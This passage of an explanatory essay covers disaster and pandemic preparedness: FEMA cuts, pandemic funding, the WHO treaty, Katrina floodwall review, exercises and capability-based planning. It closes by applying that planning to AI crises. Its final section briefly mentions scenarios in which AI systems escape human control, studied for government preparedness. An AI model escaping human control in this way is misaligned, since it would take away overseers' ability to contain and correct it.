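The 2006 law has given opponents of the cuts legal grounds to challenge them. Unions and nonprofit groups invoked it in January 2026 when they sued over the dismissal of hundreds of employees (Federal News Network, 2026). In September a federal judge ruled that a plan to halve the workforce violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). But lawsuits are slow, and a ruling cannot bring back experienced staff who have found other jobs.

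Only 14 people then working at FEMA had signed the warning by name, and the agency put all of them on paid leave. Officials reinstated them in December 2025, but the department promptly reversed the decision. In a statement carried by the television station KION, it called the reinstatement the work of "bureaucrats acting outside of their authority." The employees returned for good after eight months, The Business Journal (2026) reports. Another 154 signatories had stayed anonymous, which protected them but made it harder for outsiders to judge their expertise.

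FEMA now seems likely to survive in a more limited role. David Richardson, who led it for part of 2025 and tried to eliminate it, says the administration has abandoned that goal (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). In May 2026, a council Trump appointed recommended moving much of the responsibility for disaster response to state and local governments, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*. In September, Hamilton defined emergency management more narrowly, as coordinating the emergency services so that people, property and essential operations come through a disaster. His definition doesn't mention preventing disasters or rebuilding after them (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*). The next month, the administration's disaster chief told state officials to build up enough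 money and staff to handle most disasters without federal help (Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own*, 2026).

This has some merit, because a state that expects Washington to pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it, and local officials know their own roads and hospitals. However, a poor state can face a disaster far beyond its means, as Louisiana did in 2005, and each state would need its own reserve for emergencies that strike only a few states in any year. According to an independent analysis described in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the council's plan would also limit survivors' access to aid. States do not know what support to expect, according to Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*. That uncertainty may be worse than either a generous system or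 a strict one, because states cannot budget for it.

### Panic and neglect

Global health experts describe the funding of pandemic preparedness as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments find large sums during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. During the Zika epidemic of 2016, for example, President Barack Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February, and Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September. In the meantime, officials moved more than half a billion dollars to the Zika response, most of it left over from the Ebola emergency.

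After Covid-19, governments tried to break the cycle with the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank since 2022. The fund helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Over the fund's first years, donors pledged much less in total than the estimated need for a single year.

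The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), whose 2019 report had warned of a fast-moving respiratory germ, concluded in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026) that "the world is not safer from pandemics". It found that new programmes had helped, but that political division, ecological damage and more travel had offset the gains, and that development aid had fallen to its lowest level since 2009. The board's most telling example is that poor countries waited 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines and almost two years for mpox vaccines. The mpox delay is harder to excuse because a vaccine already existed, whereas scientists had to invent one for Covid-19.

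The verdict should be treated with some caution. The GPMB's *A World on the Edge* (2026) concentrates on the damage done by six international emergencies of the past decade. Damage depends partly on which germs appeared, so it is an imperfect measure of how well countries had prepared. The board also exists to argue for preparedness, though its figures on aid and vaccine delays do not depend on that argument.

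The board's own mandate ends in 2026. Its first recommendation is a permanent, independent body to do the same job.

### A treaty without its central bargain

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding and the first of its kind. It does not bind any country yet, because governments cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous germs, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

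Under the main bargain, set out in the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from that material. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO a fifth of their production, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries fear that they will hand over a virus and then be the last to get these products, while richer countries and companies fear that the conditions will slow research.

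Negotiators missed their first deadline, the assembly of May 2026. At the September talks they were still discussing what a country must do after detecting a virus, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to leave out influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Delegates told Ramakrishnan that the mood was calm and there was no reason to rush. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target.

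The United States will not take part. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and ended its participation in the negotiations. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The country's absence weakens the bargain, because American companies make many of the vaccines and drugs that other countries hope to obtain.

### Would outside reviewers have caught the floodwall error?

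J. David Rogers, an engineer who helped investigate the levee failures, thinks the modest precaution of having an external board double-check the Corps' new floodwalls might have saved much of New Orleans. He makes this argument in the university news item *Flood damage after Katrina could have been prevented, expert says* (2015). The Corps had lost its outside geotechnical consultants several years before the test on Avoca Island.

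Outside reviewers with no budget to protect could have read the test report's warnings and asked why anyone would shorten the piles on that evidence, or why the soil samples along the canals were so far apart. They could have asked this without knowing about the gap that opened behind the walls. They might well have missed the gap, since the plastic sheet could have hidden it from them too and, like the Corps's engineers, they would have known of thousands of miles of levees that worked.

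Even if review had prevented the breaches, rain and overtopping would still have caused about a third of the flooding. Review works only if the engineers have to answer the reviewers. When the newspaper's consultant calculated a higher flood risk in 2002, the Corps disputed the model and nothing more happened. In 2007 Congress required independent review of flood projects whose failure would threaten lives. Nobody can count the errors this has prevented, but a few experts' fees are a tiny fraction of the $27 billion in property damage that the three canal breaches caused.

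### What experience of SARS taught

Several of the places that responded fastest to Covid-19 had already had outbreaks of a related virus. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after SARS and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea had built the laboratory network that Britain lacked.

But experience with SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for responding well to Covid-19. New Zealand had almost no SARS cases and still kept Covid-19 deaths very low, helped by its isolation and strict border controls. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and held a long inquiry, but was still short of protective equipment in 2020. Hong Kong, among the places SARS hit hardest, controlled Covid-19 for two years, but in early 2022 it had one of the highest death rates in the world because many of its oldest residents were unvaccinated. Its officials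 had learned from SARS how to keep a virus out, but SARS had disappeared before anyone needed to persuade old people to accept a vaccine.

A government that has not experienced an epidemic can study another country's. A briefing paper on South Korea was meant to do this, but British officials never finished it.

### Money and powers agreed beforehand

Early decisions matter most in an epidemic, but governments are least able to pay for them. Crimson Contagion showed that the US health department had little emergency money of its own. FEMA, by contrast, has a standing disaster fund. The Monitoring Board wants an international equivalent of that fund, which it calls "Day Zero" financing.

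The evidence for standing funds is mostly about the harm caused by delay. Nobody has compared similar countries with and without them, but the Zika request shows that even a willing government can lose seven months without one. Standing powers also reduce delay. If Louisiana's planners had settled in advance who could order federal buses before a disaster was declared, their 50-hour timetable would at least have been legally possible.

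Reserves are also easy to cut or divert in years without a disaster. California cut the funding for its stock of masks and ventilators, and FEMA tried to spend its prevention money on other things. Powers can also go unused, as the federal government's special authority for catastrophes did in 2005. A fund or power therefore works best with a trigger, a condition for using it that is written down in advance. Acting on the trigger should take little money or effort, because it will sometimes be a false alarm.

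### Exercises with deadlines

British officials had found many of the right problems in their exercises and then lost track of them. In 2024 Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, proposed a timetable to stop this happening again. The table applies it to Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016.

| Hallett's proposal | What it would have meant for Cygnus | What happened |
|---|---|---|
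| Publish the findings within three months | Public by January 2017 | The councils' association obtained the report in 2020 |
| Publish an action plan within six months | Public by April 2017 | An internal work plan omitted three points that ministers had agreed |
| Hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years | Another by October 2019 | None before Covid-19 |

Hallett also called for "red teams", groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, and for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and report on it publicly. The timetable alone would leave officials assessing their own work, a weakness the independent body would address.

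The government replied in January 2025, agreeing that exercises should be held regularly, and that autumn it ran a national one called Pegasus. Participants worked through how a new disease emerges, is contained and then spreads more widely, including the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. But the government did not commit to creating the independent body.

Publication has limits. GAO posts the status of each recommendation online, yet all three of its recommendations on FEMA staffing were still open, although the department had agreed with them. Public deadlines may also tempt officials to design easier exercises or soften what they write. Still, publication lets local planners read a report and act on it, which England's councils could not do with Exercise Alice.

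### Planning for abilities instead of scenarios

Britain's pandemic strategy depended on a guess about the next disease. Capability-based planning asks which abilities a government would need across many different emergencies, and then checks whether it has them. American defence planners developed the approach in the early 2000s, when they could no longer assume one particular enemy. It has five steps:

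1. Collect scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible, including some that seem unlikely.
2. List the abilities that a response might need, each as an action and its object, such as "move people without cars".
3. For every scenario, judge whether each ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.
4. Choose a rule for deciding what to build first.
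5. Compare the result with what exists, test it in exercises, and repeat the process as the dangers change.

A small invented example shows why the fourth step matters. "Essential" means that the response fails without the ability.

| Ability | Severe hurricane | Earthquake | Influenza pandemic | New virus that spreads silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agency with money to spend at once | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
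| Spare hospital capacity | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Buses with drivers | Essential | Helps | No use | No use |
| Testing and tracing on a large scale | No use | No use | Helps | Essential |
| A stock of influenza drugs | No use | No use | Helps | No use |

A planner who wants capabilities that are useful in any disaster will start with the first two rows of the table, while one who worries that a single missing piece could make the response fail will start with buses and testing. Both would put influenza drugs last, although a planner who had prepared only for influenza would have bought them first.

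The method suits dangers that people know only in outline. Officials who expect some kind of pandemic, but don't know how the virus will spread, still know they will need laboratories, beds and a chain of command. The method is less useful for finding hidden defects. A list of response abilities would not have revealed the weak clay under the 17th Street Canal. Finding it would have required engineers and outside reviewers.

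The choice of scenarios can also distort the result. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), 12 of the 15 scenarios the American government used to build its 2007 list of target capabilities involved terrorism. An ability that helped only against terrorists could therefore look more widely useful than one that helped in both a hurricane and a pandemic. A planner who ignores probabilities also treats every scenario as equally likely. In the invented example, the influenza drugs might deserve a higher place if influenza were by far the most likely of the four scenarios.

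Britain now uses a version of the method. Its National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, and a red team challenged the results for the first time.

### Carrying the lessons to AI

Mengesha and colleagues propose using the same method for emergencies caused by artificial intelligence. They argue that governments cannot rank these dangers by likelihood because experts disagree widely about what AI will be able to do and when. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, so it may miss a new kind of AI emergency.

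The researchers wrote 28 scenarios in four groups: people using AI to seize power, AI systems escaping human control, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. They listed 65 government capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. In most cases they judged that a government could not improvise the capability once the crisis had begun. Some scenarios in which AI escaped control required 12 of the 13 at once, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail.

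The abilities to mobilise the right institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing an AI system already in use. The researchers conclude that governments should name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, which costs little. The confusion over leadership in Crimson Contagion is stronger evidence for that advice than the ratings are.

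They acknowledge that the trial can show little. Team members supplied the ratings themselves, and their ratings of actions no state has ever taken are informed guesses. Another team would have chosen different scenarios. The method also identifies what a government should have, but not when to build or use it.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the safety policies of companies developing the most advanced AI concentrate on preventing harm and contain little guidance for how several companies and governments should handle a crisis together. Public health and nuclear power, both older fields, offer examples to follow. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a shared scale for describing accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during one.

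Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do if a given event occurred and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and regular drills would test them. A similar system might have exposed Louisiana's shortage of buses sooner.

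Mengesha names three ways AI differs from nuclear power and disease. Harm from AI often has no clear boundary. For example, a cyber attack could disable safety systems in a biological laboratory. The harm may also unfold too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error. Finally, the systems for nuclear power and disease developed over decades, usually after accidents, while the registry would have to work before the first major AI accident. Mengesha also accepts that the registry might give false confidence, and that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, which Lee Clarke would call fantasy documents. Drills would expose some of these plans if someone outside the companies ran the drills and published the results.
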